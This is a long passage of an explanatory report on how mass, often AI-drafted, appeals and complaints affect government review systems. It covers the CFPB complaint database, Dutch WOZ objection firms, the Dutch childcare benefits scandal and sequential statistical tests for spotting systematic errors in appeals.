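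These figures don't prove that all 2.1 million reports were wrong. The companies had been using different definitions of relief, and deleting a disputed entry may be cheaper than checking it. The bureau blamed the surge partly on AI agents, which it said helped "bad actors" flood the system. Its June statement also mentioned credit repair firms that dispute accurate information and social media influencers who encourage people to complain. But complaints had already nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

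*How Copy-Paste Credit Washers Wrecked The CFPB Database* (2026), a post on the fraud analyst's blog Frank on Fraud, reported that 59.3% of the complaint texts published in 2025 matched another word for word, up from 3.2% in 2015. This shows that people used templates, but not that their complaints were false, since honest people copy templates too.

The CFPB made it harder to complain. By February 2026, people had to click through three extra pages directing them to dispute errors with the credit reporting agency first, according to Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Makes Industry-Friendly Changes to Complaint Database* (2026). The bureau then began requiring a verified email address and mobile phone number for new accounts. It also redefined its backlog to count only complaints that had waited more than 30 days, which shrinks the reported backlog without answering any more complaints. A staffing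 proposal would have left its complaints team 40% smaller than at the start of 2025, according to WTOP's *Should you even bother making a complaint to the CFPB* (2026).

The bureau stopped publishing the texts of complaints on 14 August 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB ends publication of consumer complaint narratives and data visualizations* (2026). The CFPB argued that the texts were unverified and one-sided and had been of little use. The law still requires it to maintain the database, but outsiders can no longer read new accounts of what went wrong. Erie Meyer, the bureau's former chief technologist, called the database and its texts "the earliest warning system we have for what's breaking in the economy" in Protect Borrowers' *Trump CFPB buries financial companies abuses*.

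The bureau could no longer treat the number of complaints as a measure of how companies behave. But almost all the growth was in complaints about credit reporting. The other categories, including bank accounts, credit cards, debt collection and mortgages, received about 830,000 complaints in 2025. The bureau could have merged complaints with identical text, or withheld only the complaints about credit reports and kept publishing the rest.

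### Firms that objected for a living

Mass appeals predate chatbots. Claims companies have long filed templated claims in bulk for flight delays and personal injuries, in return for a share of the compensation. The Netherlands had a similar industry for contesting property valuations.

Dutch municipalities value every home for tax purposes under a law called the WOZ, and owners can object to the valuation. When an objection succeeds, the municipality may have to contribute to the cost of the owner's professional help. Firms therefore offered to file objections for free and earn their income from these contributions.

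The firm had more to gain from an objection than the owner did. Suppose a correct valuation would save an owner €40 in tax, a successful objection earns the firm €300 in costs, and filing one costs the firm €15. The firm breaks even if one objection in 20 succeeds. Few owners would spend an evening on a 5% chance of saving €40, but the firm can file for all of them without losing money. The filter that Shavell described still operates, but it now depends on the firm's costs and income, so it lets through many objections that are not worth the owner's time.

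Such a firm sees thousands of valuations, so it could notice that a model overvalues, say, ground-floor flats. But it has no reason to help the municipality correct the model, because the error earns it fees every year.

Schmitz and colleagues count these objections among the more serious cases in their collection because they increased in both number and complexity. They describe a narrow reform that stopped the firms from collecting fees on certain types of request. It removed a reason to file weak objections and left owners free to object themselves, but some owners lost a representative they could have had for free.

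The reform does not affect owners who use a chatbot to write the letter the firm used to write. Dutch municipalities are receiving more objections, according to *When AI floods government services* (2026) by the Dutch research organisation TNO. In one recent court case, the municipality and the judges spent a lot of time answering arguments based on sources that did not exist.

### Fees and identity checks

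Governments had responded to the surge in just over half of the cases Schmitz and colleagues collected. They introduced AI tools in 21 cases, made the service harder to use in 14 and redesigned it in 13, usually in small ways. Each kind of response changes which errors an office can see.

A fee that deters mostly weak appeals can help more wronged people, even though it also deters some of them. In the surge example, suppose a fee deters 700 of the 1,000 people with weak appeals and 100 of the 500 with good ones. The office then receives 700 appeals, decides them all and corrects 400 wrong decisions. Without the fee, it corrected 333 and its backlog grew.

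A fee for appeals changes who appears in the records. If a software fault mainly affects people on low incomes, and the 100 people who would appeal about it cannot afford the fee, the office may receive no appeals about that fault. Without the fee, it would have decided about 67 of them a month. Returning the fee to people who win would discourage weak appeals more than strong ones, but people would still need the money upfront. In many places, the law also forbids charging people who apply for welfare. Australia's government has considered bringing back fees for information requests, partly because of AI-written requests.

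Identity checks help when one person or program files many appeals, because they make it possible to limit the number per person. They also bring the number of appeals closer to the number of people appealing. In 2025, companies returned about 302,200 CFPB complaints as duplicates. But identity checks don't stop real people from filing weak appeals, and they may exclude people who have no mobile phone or rely on a relative to complain. The CFPB has been preparing guidance for people who complain on behalf of ageing parents or spouses in the armed forces.

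A scheme meant to reveal a company's errors also should not let the company decide which complaints count. A company that receives a complaint through the CFPB can return it on suspicion of fraud, which keeps it out of the public database. According to the CFPB, companies returned about 469,800 complaints for this reason in 2025, and one of the three national credit reporting agencies returned more than 90% of them. That agency may have received more fraudulent complaints, or it may have been quicker to suspect fraud. The bureau has acknowledged that companies applied such categories differently.

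### Word limits and web forms

Some offices limit the length of appeals, because fees and identity checks do not make them shorter. Ireland's Commissioner for Environmental Information hears appeals from people whose requests for environmental information a public body has refused. In April 2026 the office, which already charged €50 per appeal, stopped accepting appeals by email. People must now write by post or use a web form that limits the number of words, according to TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026).

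Internal emails show that officials had doubts about the form. One pointed out that people could paste a chatbot's text into it. Another worried about accessibility and suggested encouraging people to use the form while keeping other routes open. A third said the office had not yet seen many such appeals but was sure they were coming. A colleague argued that the form would at least make it quicker to find the complaint, because with very long appeals "you are at risk of missing something". The office told TheStory.ie that it had no evidence of automated appeals, but that AI-written correspondence could be inaccurate and contain a lot of irrelevant material. It also said its access officer would help people with disabilities.

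Short, structured appeals should make faults easier to find. If a form asks for the date of the decision, the amount and the reason the agency gave, an analyst can compare thousands of appeals without reading a letter from each person. But a form that offers only a list of problems can cover only those its designers thought of. The Michigan woman with the averaged wages would have ticked "my earnings are wrong", and the analyst would not have learned why. A short free-text box, with room for attached documents, gives analysts some chance of learning about an unexpected fault.

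Closing a channel may also delay complaints rather than prevent them. In mid-2023 the UK's Pensions Ombudsman was without its online form for a time, and complaints surged when it returned, as Rosenbaum noted. Anyone reading the monthly figures without knowing this would have seen a quiet period followed by a crisis.

The mildest measure is to ask people to check their letters. In *Freedom of information (FOI) and artificial intelligence*, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates access to public records, suggests a website notice in which public bodies ask people who use AI to check that the final wording reflects what they want to know. This excludes nobody, but it probably has the least effect on people who do not read their letters before sending them.

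### Deciding similar cases together

Suppose that 300 of the 500 justified appeals in the example come from one fault. The office could investigate the common question once, which might take as much time as 20 ordinary appeals, and apply the answer to all 300. It would then have time to decide 980 of the remaining 1,200 appeals, and would correct about 163 of the 200 justified ones. In total it would correct about 463 errors, more than with the triage in the table, without new staff. Grouping would also identify the fault, which triage does not.

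Grouping appeals by their underlying problem is difficult. Two identical letters may come from the same chatbot or website and concern unrelated problems, and two people with the same problem may describe it differently. An office that groups appeals by wording will learn mostly about templates. In some of the consultation cases collected by Schmitz and colleagues, German and Japanese authorities dismissed responses in batches. That is reasonable for a thousand copies of one opinion, but an appeal concerns a particular person's money, and a batch may include somebody whose facts are different.

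The Housing Ombudsman groups complaints by what the landlord did. According to its *Reports and data*, it can issue "wider orders", which require a landlord to fix a failing that affects more than one resident. The Housing Ombudsman (2026) explained in June that when its data show the same failing repeatedly, it asks the landlord what is causing it and looks at policies, processes, computer systems and management. These powers can help tenants who have not complained. It takes more work to find a common cause statistically when nobody has identified it in advance.

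### AI on the reviewers' side

Most of the AI tools in the cases collected by Schmitz and colleagues handle a single step. Brazil's benefits agency uses one to look for AI-generated fake medical certificates, and some British planning authorities use them to analyse the sentiment of public comments. Wiltshire Council, in southwest England, is considering AI that would summarise long emails and draft first replies, according to 凤凰网. More ambitious uses could greatly increase capacity, but the law often forbids software from making the final decision.

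A program may help most in detecting faults simply by labeling each appeal on the day it arrives with its subject, the rule in dispute and the reason the agency gave. After a year, the overloaded office has 6,000 appeals with no outcome yet. Labels would show a sudden cluster about one rule long before a reviewer reached those appeals.

Summaries and drafts are riskier. A summary of a 200-page letter saves hours, but it may leave out the odd detail that would have revealed a new kind of error. A reviewer who starts from a draft refusal may look less hard for reasons to disagree, as Mello and colleagues feared with doctors at insurance companies. Sorting software that learns from past results will also rank last the kinds of appeal that past reviewers wrongly rejected. If people regularly checked a random sample of the lowest-ranked appeals, they would catch some of these mistakes.

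### The argument about friction

Making a service harder to use is the quickest response to a surge. It needs little new technology, it has worked before, and an office can do it while the surge is under way. Schmitz and colleagues expect it to be enough to prevent most breakdowns, but they warn that fees, in-person appointments and closed channels disproportionately deter people who are poorer, less comfortable with computers or vulnerable in other ways. Some barriers also become less effective as AI improves. Software can now pass many of the visual puzzles meant to block it, so a puzzle may stop a confused pensioner and let a bot through. mySociety warns of "unconsidered rationing", in which an office recreates the old obstacles without deciding whom it wants to keep out.

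There is still a serious case for friction. Without a fee, an overloaded office has a queue, which is also an obstacle. A family without savings may not be able to wait six months for a correct benefit decision the way a family with savings can. A backlog that grows every month can do more harm to vulnerable people than a modest fee with exemptions for those on low incomes, and the fee example above shows that such a fee can help more wronged people in total.

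That argument depends on the share of appeals that have merit. Friction made sense in the example because two thirds of the appeals were weak. At the Housing Ombudsman, where investigators uphold most complaints, the same fee would mainly turn away people with valid complaints. Before adding an obstacle, an office should therefore fully decide a random sample of the new appeals to see how many have merit. An office that can decide 1,000 appeals a month would need about four working days for a sample of 200.

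Redesigning forms, linking records and introducing digital identity can take years and often require new laws. Schmitz and colleagues recommend that governments find out now which services are most exposed, add digital identity to those services and settle which responses the law allows. An office that has done none of this when a surge arrives will probably choose the fee, because it can't introduce any other measure in time.

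## When reviewers apply the same faulty rule: the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Between 2011 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority made many parents repay a whole year's childcare benefit because they could not prove part of their childcare costs. Many who appealed lost, as the officials and judges who reviewed the demands applied the same rule. An overloaded office, by contrast, can still grant a justified appeal once a reviewer reads it.

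The scandal is also known for a risk-scoring model that used nationality as a factor in selecting whom to check. Appeals helped to overturn the repayment rule after eight years, but they revealed nothing about the model.

### How the benefit worked

The Netherlands introduced childcare benefit in 2005 to make it easier for parents to work. Parents choose a nursery or childminder, and the state covers part of the cost, depending on their income. The benefits office, a department of the tax authority, pays the money in advance and settles the final amount after the year ends. In 2019 it paid more than €3 billion to 656,000 parents, according to Raad van State's *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021). The average family had childcare costs of €6,500, received €4,700 and paid the other €1,800 itself. The Raad van State, or Council of State, includes the country's highest general administrative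 court, which examined its own part in the scandal in this report.

Before 2012 the office paid the advance to the parents, who then had to pay the childminder and keep proof. Many kept no records, and some gave their official login details to people who claimed in their names. The office checked little before paying. It started checking systematically only after 2009, when it also reviewed the years since 2005, so a family could receive repayment demands for several years at once.

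The Council of State also has a separate division that advises on bills. In 2004 it recommended a hardship clause, which would have let the office depart from the standard rules in distressing cases. The government refused because the office had to handle so many payments that it needed to work like a machine, according to *Ongekend onrecht* (2020). The report came from a committee of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that had questioned ministers and officials under oath. Parliament considered adding the clause itself, but passed the law without it.

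### How the office chose whom to check

From 2013, the benefits office used a model to help choose which applications staff would check by hand. The model was trained on earlier applications that staff had marked as correct or incorrect. It gave each application a risk score but did not decide that anyone owed money. Until 2018, one of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Staff checked the applications with the highest scores without being told the reasons for the scores.

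Officials also targeted whole groups of families. A fraud team called CAF investigated childminding agencies and others it suspected of enabling fraud, and the office then acted against all of an agency's customers together. The office called one version of this approach "80/20", which the Tweede Kamer described as accepting the risk of hitting honest parents, who had no way to escape. The families in the best-known part of the scandal came to the office's attention through their agency rather than through the model. The model also cannot account for the demands the office sent before 2013.

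Biased selection is very hard to detect from appeals. Suppose 100,000 applicants are Dutch and 20,000 are not, and 5% of each group have incomplete records. If the model selects 2% of the Dutch applicants and 10% of the others for staff to check, each group receives 2,000 checks and 100 demands for repayment. A non-Dutch applicant is then five times as likely to receive a demand, even though both groups keep equally good records.

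All 200 letters would truthfully state that the parent's records were incomplete. A judge who read every appeal would find nothing wrong with the selection, because the files do not show which applicants were never checked. Even a judge who knew each parent's nationality would see an even split between Dutch and non-Dutch parents, and would recognise the problem only if they knew that just one applicant in six was not Dutch.

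### All or nothing

Once the benefits office had chosen a family, it asked for proof of payment and a valid contract with the childminder. The law did not state what should happen to parents who could prove only part of their costs. The office interpreted the law to mean that these parents had no right to any benefit for that year. This became known as the "all or nothing" rule.

In October 2019 the Council finally rejected the rule in two cases, one of which shows how much the rule added. The parents in that case had received €15,937 in each of two years.

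| Year | Amount not accounted for | Repayment under "all or nothing" | Approximate repayment in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | €2,174 | €15,937 | €2,174 |
| 2015 | €8,016 | €15,937 | €8,016 |

The parents' mistake in 2014 was about a quarter the size of their 2015 mistake, but the rule set the same repayment for both. Other shortfalls were far smaller. In a widely quoted case, a parent who could not account for €190 had to repay thousands.

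The benefits office defended the rule in court as a deterrent. It argued that if it reclaimed only the missing contribution, parents would have little reason to pay their share, because they were unlikely to be caught. The average figures for 2019 suggest that the rule was also a poor deterrent. A parent who kept back the €1,800 contribution risked losing €4,700, so a parent who cared only about money would be deterred only if the chance of getting caught was above 38%. If checks were as rare as the office maintained, the rule mostly imposed very large bills on the parents who happened to be checked.

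The office could also decide that a parent had acted with intent or gross negligence. Parents with that label could not get an affordable payment plan.

### Objections and missing papers

A parent had to object to the benefits office first, then appeal to a district court and finally to the Council of State. The objection was the easiest opportunity to catch a mistake, but the office rarely held a hearing. According to a 2021 lecture published by the Nationaal Archief, the Dutch national archives, the office's fraud team handled objections from parents with the fraud label and rejected them automatically.

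Objections and court cases took so long that the Council was still ruling in 2016 on benefits paid before 2010. That June, it ruled that the office could not reclaim money if it had asked for a parent's documents, received them and then left them untouched for at least three years.

At the district courts, many parents appeared without a lawyer. The courts' own review found that appellants withdrew 21.2% of cases before the hearing and another 5.1% at the hearing or later. Some parents gave up, but the figures do not show why others withdrew. Schuurmans (2021), a professor of administrative law, was shocked by these figures because administrative courts pride themselves on being easy to use.

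The law required the benefits office to give the judge every document relevant to a case. The national archives' lecture alleges that the office withheld information that helped parents, such as proof they had sent in later and notes of their phone calls. Tweede Kamer found that in several cases officials had chosen what to disclose, including in court files, based on the legal or political result they wanted.

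The Council of State (Raad van State) accepts that investigations by others showed the office had held documents back, but reports no sign of this in the appeals it heard. This is weak reassurance, because a judge would not notice that a phone note was missing if nobody had mentioned it. Parents and lawyers complained to the Council that papers they had sent in were missing from the file. In some cases it let them submit the information again, which solved the problem for those parents but did not show how often papers went missing.

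### The judges who disagreed

The early appeals made the strict rule look reasonable. In many cases from 2010 to 2013, the parents had no proof of any payment and no written contract, and some district judges saw strong signs of deliberate abuse. The Council accepted the rule in 2011 and 2012. In one of those cases, the parents could account for only €1,600 of €60,000. The Council had received few childcare benefit appeals by then, only 24 from 2008 to 2010 and 128 in 2011.

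From the end of 2012, the Council regularly saw parents who could prove only part of their costs. The district court in Rotterdam began to rule that these parents should repay in proportion to the costs they could not prove. It wrote to the Council to explain why, and judges from both levels discussed the letter at an informal meeting in February 2014. The Council discussed it again internally, kept the rule and never replied. Its later judgments did not address Rotterdam's arguments either.

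District judges could still rule for parents, but they knew that the Council would overturn such a judgment if the benefits office appealed. More than 60 judges took part in the Council's childcare benefit cases over the years, but they all applied one interpretation, which the Council had settled early.

### Why the Council held on

In its first judgments, the Council read the law as leaving no room to weigh the consequences for a parent, partly because parliament had chosen not to include a hardship clause. When the consequences began to look unjust, this reading kept the Council from considering them. The Council describes this as swimming into a legal fish trap of its own making. Judges and lawyers debated the rule intensively in 2014 and 2016. Some later reported that colleagues had put great weight on treating like cases alike, and that they had found it hard to raise their own discomfort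 with the results.

The Council also relied on what the benefits office told it. When judges asked what a demand would do to a family, the office's representatives said parents could have a payment plan unless they had acted with intent or gross negligence. After 24 monthly instalments that suited their means, the office would not collect the rest. In practice, the office could ignore some of the parents' other debts when calculating what they could afford. The judges saw little of this because a different court heard disputes over debt collection.

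From 2015 the Council's judges increasingly helped the two sides to settle. They reached about 100 settlements, which often gave the parent a better decision or a payment plan. The Council did not register or publish the settlements or tell the district courts about them. It recorded settled appeals as withdrawn, so settlements made up about two thirds of the 154 withdrawals at the Council from 2015 to 2020. Anyone judging the rule by the published outcomes would have missed the cases in which the judges themselves had found its result hard to accept. The Council concluded that settling had probably kept it from changing the rule.

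The political climate also favoured strictness. In 2013 news broke of the "Bulgarian fraud", in which organised groups had claimed Dutch benefits, and MPs repeatedly criticised ministers for being too lenient. In 2014 parliament voted down a request to investigate how harsh the repayments were.

People still disagree about who was mainly responsible. The Tweede Kamer held that the law did not make the harsh rule inevitable and that the administrative courts had neglected their duty to protect people. Van Ettekoven (2021), who chaired the Council's judicial division, replied that it was highly unusual for a parliamentary committee to judge the highest administrative court in this way. Most of the legal scholars who have since commented think the Council misread the law, though a minority defend its reading. Hardly any of these scholars had criticised that reading before October 2019.

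Most of this is the Council's own account of its internal discussions, which outsiders have limited means of checking. When a parliamentary inquiry questioned a Rotterdam judge who had handled these cases, its chair began by promising to respect the secrecy of judges' deliberations, according to the transcript published by the Tweede Kamer (2023).

### What one lawyer could see

Eva González Pérez, a lawyer from the south of the Netherlands, had many clients who used Dadim, a childminding agency in Eindhoven that her husband ran. The benefits office had abruptly stopped their payments in 2014. An official who handled one of their objections saw a parent with incomplete papers, but González Pérez could compare the letters and saw that the office had treated Dadim's customers alike, whatever their circumstances. She had come across CAF 11, the fraud team's eleventh investigation.

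She could pool the cases because she knew that the parents had an agency in common, which the individual files did not show. The office also knew this and had far more cases, but it had grouped the families to act against them.

Her clients lost their objections and their cases at the district court. In March 2017 the Council ruled for a parent in the CAF 11 group because the office had stopped the payments carelessly and broken the rules on suspending them. Other families won on the same grounds. Two days after the judgment, a senior legal specialist in the benefits office wrote a sharply critical memo about the affair, but the office did not act on it.

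The National Ombudsman reported on 232 of these families in August 2017. The report, *Geen powerplay maar fair play* ("No power play but fair play"), found that the office had treated them with disproportionate harshness and left them in serious financial trouble and uncertainty for years.

The government treated CAF 11 as an isolated case whose problems it had already solved. The Council thought the criticism did not apply to it, since it had ruled in favor of these parents. But the name CAF 11 implied ten earlier investigations, and the "all or nothing" rule also applied to parents the team had never investigated.

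The way González Pérez found her cases explains part of this misunderstanding. They came from clients of one agency, so they could not show whether other parents had the same problem, or which part of it came from a rule that applied to everyone. Pooling cases from several agencies would have separated the effects of that rule from problems specific to one agency.

In August 2013 an official at the social affairs ministry, which was responsible for childcare benefit policy, had warned that full repayment was a heavy punishment for parents who did not know what they had done wrong. Staff in the benefits office also concluded that year that full repayment was disproportionate, but their plan to address this led to no change.

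### The rule falls and the model comes to light

The Council abandoned "all or nothing" in two judgments on 23 October 2019. It now read the same law as requiring the office to weigh the size of a mistake against the consequences for the parent. It also invited parents who had lost under the old rule to ask for a new decision. The Council dealt with 342 childcare benefit appeals in 2015, the peak year, 71 in 2019 and nine in 2020.

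The use of nationality came to light outside the appeals. RTL and Trouw, two Dutch news organisations, jointly reported that the benefits office might have profiled people by ethnicity. According to Computable, a Dutch technology news site, the data protection authority was looking into at least two indications of this. Raad van State notes that no parent had complained about risk profiles or nationality in an appeal to it. Parents could hardly have done so, since they did not know how the office had selected them.

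Even the regulator struggled to get the information. It opened its investigation in April 2019 and in July asked the benefits office how the office used nationality. When the answer was late, the regulator formally demanded one by 20 September, according to an internal memo, Ministerie van Financiën's *reactie op verzoek om inlichtingen inzake onderzoek Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens naar Belastingdienst/Toeslagen* (2019).

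The regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, reported in July 2020 that the tax authority had broken privacy law in three ways. The tax authority had used nationality in its risk model and to search for organised fraud, and the regulator judged both uses discriminatory. It had also kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationality, which did not affect entitlement to the benefit and which it should have deleted by January 2014, as Computable reported. The regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million, and the finance ministry accepted the regulator's conclusions. Because the regulator could demand data on everyone in the system, it found in about 15 months what more than a decade of appeals had not shown.

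### Compensation

The government announced the first compensation in November 2019, for the CAF 11 families, and later extended it to parents from other fraud investigations, according to *Update Subsidieregeling pakket rechtsbijstand herstelregelingen Kinderopvangtoeslag*, a notice from the Dutch legal aid board (Raad voor Rechtsbijstand). It then opened a general scheme. Families therefore received help roughly in the order somebody had noticed them, rather than in order of need.

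Parents had to apply to the scheme, whereas Michigan eventually reviewed the cases of people who had never appealed. By early 2025 about 69,000 had applied, and the government had accepted more than 40,000 of them as victims. The process has been slow and cost billions of euros. When ministers proposed to widen the scheme further, the advisory division of the Raad van State warned that the generous but coarse criteria would treat people more unequally and might cause more delays.

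In 2024 a second, wider parliamentary inquiry reported on the government's fight against fraud. Its members told the Tweede Kamer that something similar could happen again. In a later debate, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Rapport parlementaire enquêtecommissie Fraudebeleid en Dienstverlening*, one MP urged colleagues to press the cabinet for a better response to the inquiry.

### Would ten times as many appeals have helped?

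Most affected families never reached the Council. It received 1,875 appeals about childcare benefit from 2008 to 2020, over all sorts of disputes. Even if each had come from a different family among the 40,000 or more whom the government later recognised as victims, fewer than 5% of them would have reached it. An AI tool that explained the letters and drafted the appeals could have helped many more families appeal.

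The best evidence that more appeals would have mattered comes from the first of the October 2019 judgments, in which the Council wrote that the large number of similar cases over the years had gradually made clear how serious the financial consequences were. If the judges learned this from the cases, they could have learned it sooner from ten times as many. That would also have meant about 240 appeals before 2011, when the Council had yet to settle on the strict reading. Some would probably have come from parents with small gaps in their records, who would have shown the judges what the rule did to them. It would also have been hard to hide 1,000 settlements.

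If more parents had appealed to the district courts, there would also have been more judgments like Rotterdam's. Suppose each district judge has a 10% chance of rejecting a bad rule. If ten judges each hear one appeal and decide independently, the chance that at least one rejects the rule is 65%, and with 50 judges it is above 99%.

But Dutch lower courts had already issued dissenting judgments. When a higher court overturns every such judgment, many independent chances to correct the rule are reduced to a single decision. The Council had Rotterdam's argument in writing by early 2014, debated the rule that year and again in 2016, and kept it. A hundred more letters making the same legal argument would probably have received the same answer.

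A surge in appeals might have strengthened the faulty rule. The Council issued 11,799 rulings in 2015, and ten times that year's 342 appeals would have added about 3,100 cases. The Council has admitted that it relied on standard passages of text in its judgments and has promised to use them more sparingly. A quarter more work would have given its judges a strong reason to use them more. The benefits office held few hearings, so more objections there could have produced more standard refusals.

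The strongest reason to doubt that the number of appeals was decisive is that the judges lacked information about families' finances. They believed the office's assurances about payment plans. An appeal that listed a family's income, its debts and what the office had seized would have challenged those assurances in a way that a better legal argument could not. Ten thousand letters about proportionality drafted by the same chatbot would not have included these details unless the chatbot had asked each parent for them.

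More appeals with that information could plausibly have changed the rule by about 2016, when the Council was already making exceptions to it. A change before 2013 is much less likely, because most appeals then came from parents who could prove almost nothing, and the benefits office was still working through its oldest cases. Even a change in 2016 would have come too late for most of the parents who had already lost. It also would not have helped parents who could prove no payments, since a proportional rule would still have required them to repay everything. No number of appeals would have exposed the use of nationality, because none of the files contained a comparison between the people the office checked and those it did not.

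### What reviewers need

Appeals can expose a faulty rule only if the reviewer can reject it. The Council was always formally able to do so, and in 2019 it changed its reading of the law without any new legislation from parliament. District judges had the same formal freedom but little reason to use it when they expected to be overturned. Independence therefore also depends on what happens to reviewers who disagree. The Council now recommends that judges periodically re-examine strict rules, assign a colleague to argue the opposite side in pivotal cases and keep a register of settlements, all of which take more work than answering Rotterdam's letter would have.

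The reversal rate means little unless reviewers judge the rule independently. Michigan's judges rarely upheld the unemployment agency's fraud findings, which was a clear warning. At the Council of State, parents won on some other points, but none defeated the "all or nothing" rule itself before October 2019. An outsider who took a low reversal rate as proof of good decisions would have concluded that the rule was sound. Under Robodebt, by contrast, the tribunal rejected the government's method, and the failure came later.

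Reviewers also need information that the organisation under challenge has not filtered. For a single case, they need the full record, including phone notes and everything the person has sent in, and the appellant needs a copy so that they can look for gaps too. To judge the selection, reviewers need to know why the software picked the person, how many people in each group applied, and how many of those it checked. A judge in one family's case would rarely have a legal reason to ask for those totals, because they do not affect whether the family paid its childminder. A regulator or auditor can ask for them without waiting for anyone to appeal.

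## Finding a systematic error in many appeals

In the example of biased checks at the Dutch benefits office, parents without Dutch nationality made up a sixth of applicants but received half of the repayment demands. If everyone who received a demand was equally likely to appeal, these parents would have filed half of the appeals, three times their share of applicants. An analyst could see this by comparing the appeals with a breakdown of all applicants by nationality.

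*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test based on this comparison. It covers reports of harm in general, including vaccine side effects, but an appeal can serve as such a report.

### Comparing shares

The analyst starts with a list of groups to watch. A group can be any set of people the agency can identify from its records, such as women over 65 or everyone in one postcode, and one person can belong to several groups. A group's over-representation, β, is its share of the appeals divided by its share of the people subject to the system.

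Suppose seasonal workers are 10% of the people claiming a benefit and 25% of those who appeal. Their β is 2.5.

The people who appeal have to be compared with everyone subject to the system, not only with those it refused. If a faulty rule refuses too many seasonal workers, they will be over-represented among both appeals and refusals, so comparing the two would hide the fault.

A high β does not prove that the system treats a group worse, because its members may simply be quicker to appeal. Dai and colleagues therefore look at how many appeals a group files for each wrong decision it suffers, counting unfounded appeals too. Dividing that number by the average for all claimants gives the group's relative readiness to appeal. Then:

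over-representation = relative risk × relative readiness to appeal

Relative risk here is the group's rate of wrong decisions divided by the average rate. If the analyst can assume that the group's readiness is at most *b* times the average, it follows that:

relative risk ≥ β / *b*

If seasonal workers are at most 1.25 times as ready to appeal as the average claimant, their relative risk is at least 2.5 / 1.25 = 2, meaning the system wrongs them at least twice as often.

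If an AI appeal tool spreads mainly among seasonal workers, perhaps because their union recommends it, and their readiness to appeal rises to 2.5 times the average, the minimum relative risk falls to 2.5 / 2.5 = 1. That is the average risk, so the figures no longer prove that seasonal workers face a higher one. The table shows two agencies, each with 100,000 claimants, 1,000 wrong decisions and 1,000 appeals.

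| | Agency with a faulty rule | Agency whose seasonal workers use an appeal tool |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions against 10,000 seasonal workers | 200 | 100 |
| Wrong decisions against 90,000 other claimants | 800 | 900 |
| Appeals from seasonal workers | 250 | 250 |
| Appeals from other claimants | 750 | 750 |
| Seasonal workers' appeals per wrong decision | 1.25 | 2.5 |

An analyst who has only the appeals cannot tell these agencies apart and needs another source for the value of *b*. Asking appellants whether they used a tool would help. So would running the test only on appeals that people won, which would remove most of the unfounded ones. Some of the tool's effect would remain, because a tool can also lead wronged people to appeal when they would otherwise have given up, and it does this only in the group that uses it.

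A group's share of claimants can also mislead if it changes during the year. Seasonal workers might be 10% of claimants over the year but 25% in November, after the harvest. An analyst who compared November's appeals with the annual figure would find a β of 2.5 every autumn, even if the system had no fault. Dai and colleagues consider changing shares easy to handle statistically, but the agency would have to supply up-to-date figures.

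### Testing as the appeals arrive

An analyst who collects appeals for a year before testing them may find a fault a year late. Testing after every appeal produces too many false alarms, because an ordinary significance test is designed for a single look at the data. Anyone who runs such a test after each toss of a fair coin will, after enough tosses, conclude that the coin is biased.

One of the tests Dai and colleagues use avoids this by working like a series of bets. The analyst starts with an imaginary $1 and bets against the claim that seasonal workers file at most 20% of appeals, which is twice their share of claimants. Each appeal from a seasonal worker raises the money by 25%, and each appeal from anyone else lowers it by 6.25%. If the true share is 20%, the gains and losses cancel out on average:

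0.2 × 1.25 + 0.8 × 0.9375 = 1

A gambler in a fair game has at most a one in 20 chance of turning $1 into $20, however long the game lasts. The analyst can therefore check the total after every appeal and raise an alarm at $20, and the overall risk of a false alarm is at most 5%.

If the true share is 25%, the money roughly doubles with every 100 appeals and reaches $20 after about 400. The analyst does not know the best bet size in advance, so the method adjusts the bet after each appeal and needs somewhat more appeals.

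Watching 20 groups creates 20 chances of a false alarm. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted risk by the number of groups. The money bet on any one group must then reach $400 instead of $20, which takes about 810 appeals in this example. Because the money grows exponentially, the number of appeals needed rises slowly as groups are added. With 10,000 groups, about 1,650 appeals would be enough.

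The alarm shows that the over-representation is above 2, not that it is 2.5. With *b* at 1.25, this guarantees a relative risk above 1.6. Dai and colleagues suggest starting with a low limit and rerunning the test with higher ones, and these reruns do not invalidate the test. With a limit of 15% instead of 20%, the alarm would come after about 180 appeals.

The size of the group matters more than the number of groups. A group with 1% of claimants and 2.5% of appeals is as over-represented as the seasonal workers, but showing that its share of appeals is more than twice its share of claimants would take about 10,000 appeals. A fault that mainly harms a small group can therefore go unnoticed in an office that hears few appeals. Cheaper appeals help here, provided they do not also change who appeals. Large differences in large groups show up quickly. In the Dutch example, about 100 appeals would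 have shown that parents without Dutch nationality were over-represented by more than a factor of two.

The Bonferroni correction works less well when a fault harms many groups at once, because each group must trigger the alarm on its own evidence. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) studies ways to merge the evidence. Suppose an inspector samples decisions from 20 regional offices, and the money bet on each office has reached $3. None is close to $400, but if the samples are independent, the inspector can multiply the 20 amounts to get about $3.5 billion.

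Multiplying works poorly if only one office has a fault, because losing bets on the other 19 reduce the product. Bharti and colleagues therefore propose a balanced test, which is about as fast as the Bonferroni version when few groups are affected and much faster when many are. The merged alarm shows that at least one group is affected, but doesn't identify which. The method also suits inspections better than appeals, since it needs a new observation from every group at each step.

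### Trials on vaccines and mortgages

Dai and colleagues tried their test on a case with a known answer. Covid-19 vaccines can cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, mainly in young men. In the US, patients, health workers and manufacturers report suspected side effects to a federal database, the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). Dai and colleagues ran the test on the Covid-19 vaccine reports that mentioned myocarditis, in the order they had arrived, and monitored 29 groups defined by age and sex. They allowed a 10% risk of a false alarm.

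With β set at 2, the betting-style test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021. It flagged boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May, around the time regulators first authorised a vaccine for children aged 12 to 15. With β set at 3, it still flagged the young men after 80 reports, on 5 April. Later studies confirmed that young men were the group most at risk. To see how much the result depended on the order of the reports, Dai and colleagues shuffled them 100 times. In about 80 of the shuffles, the test raised an alarm by the hundredth report.

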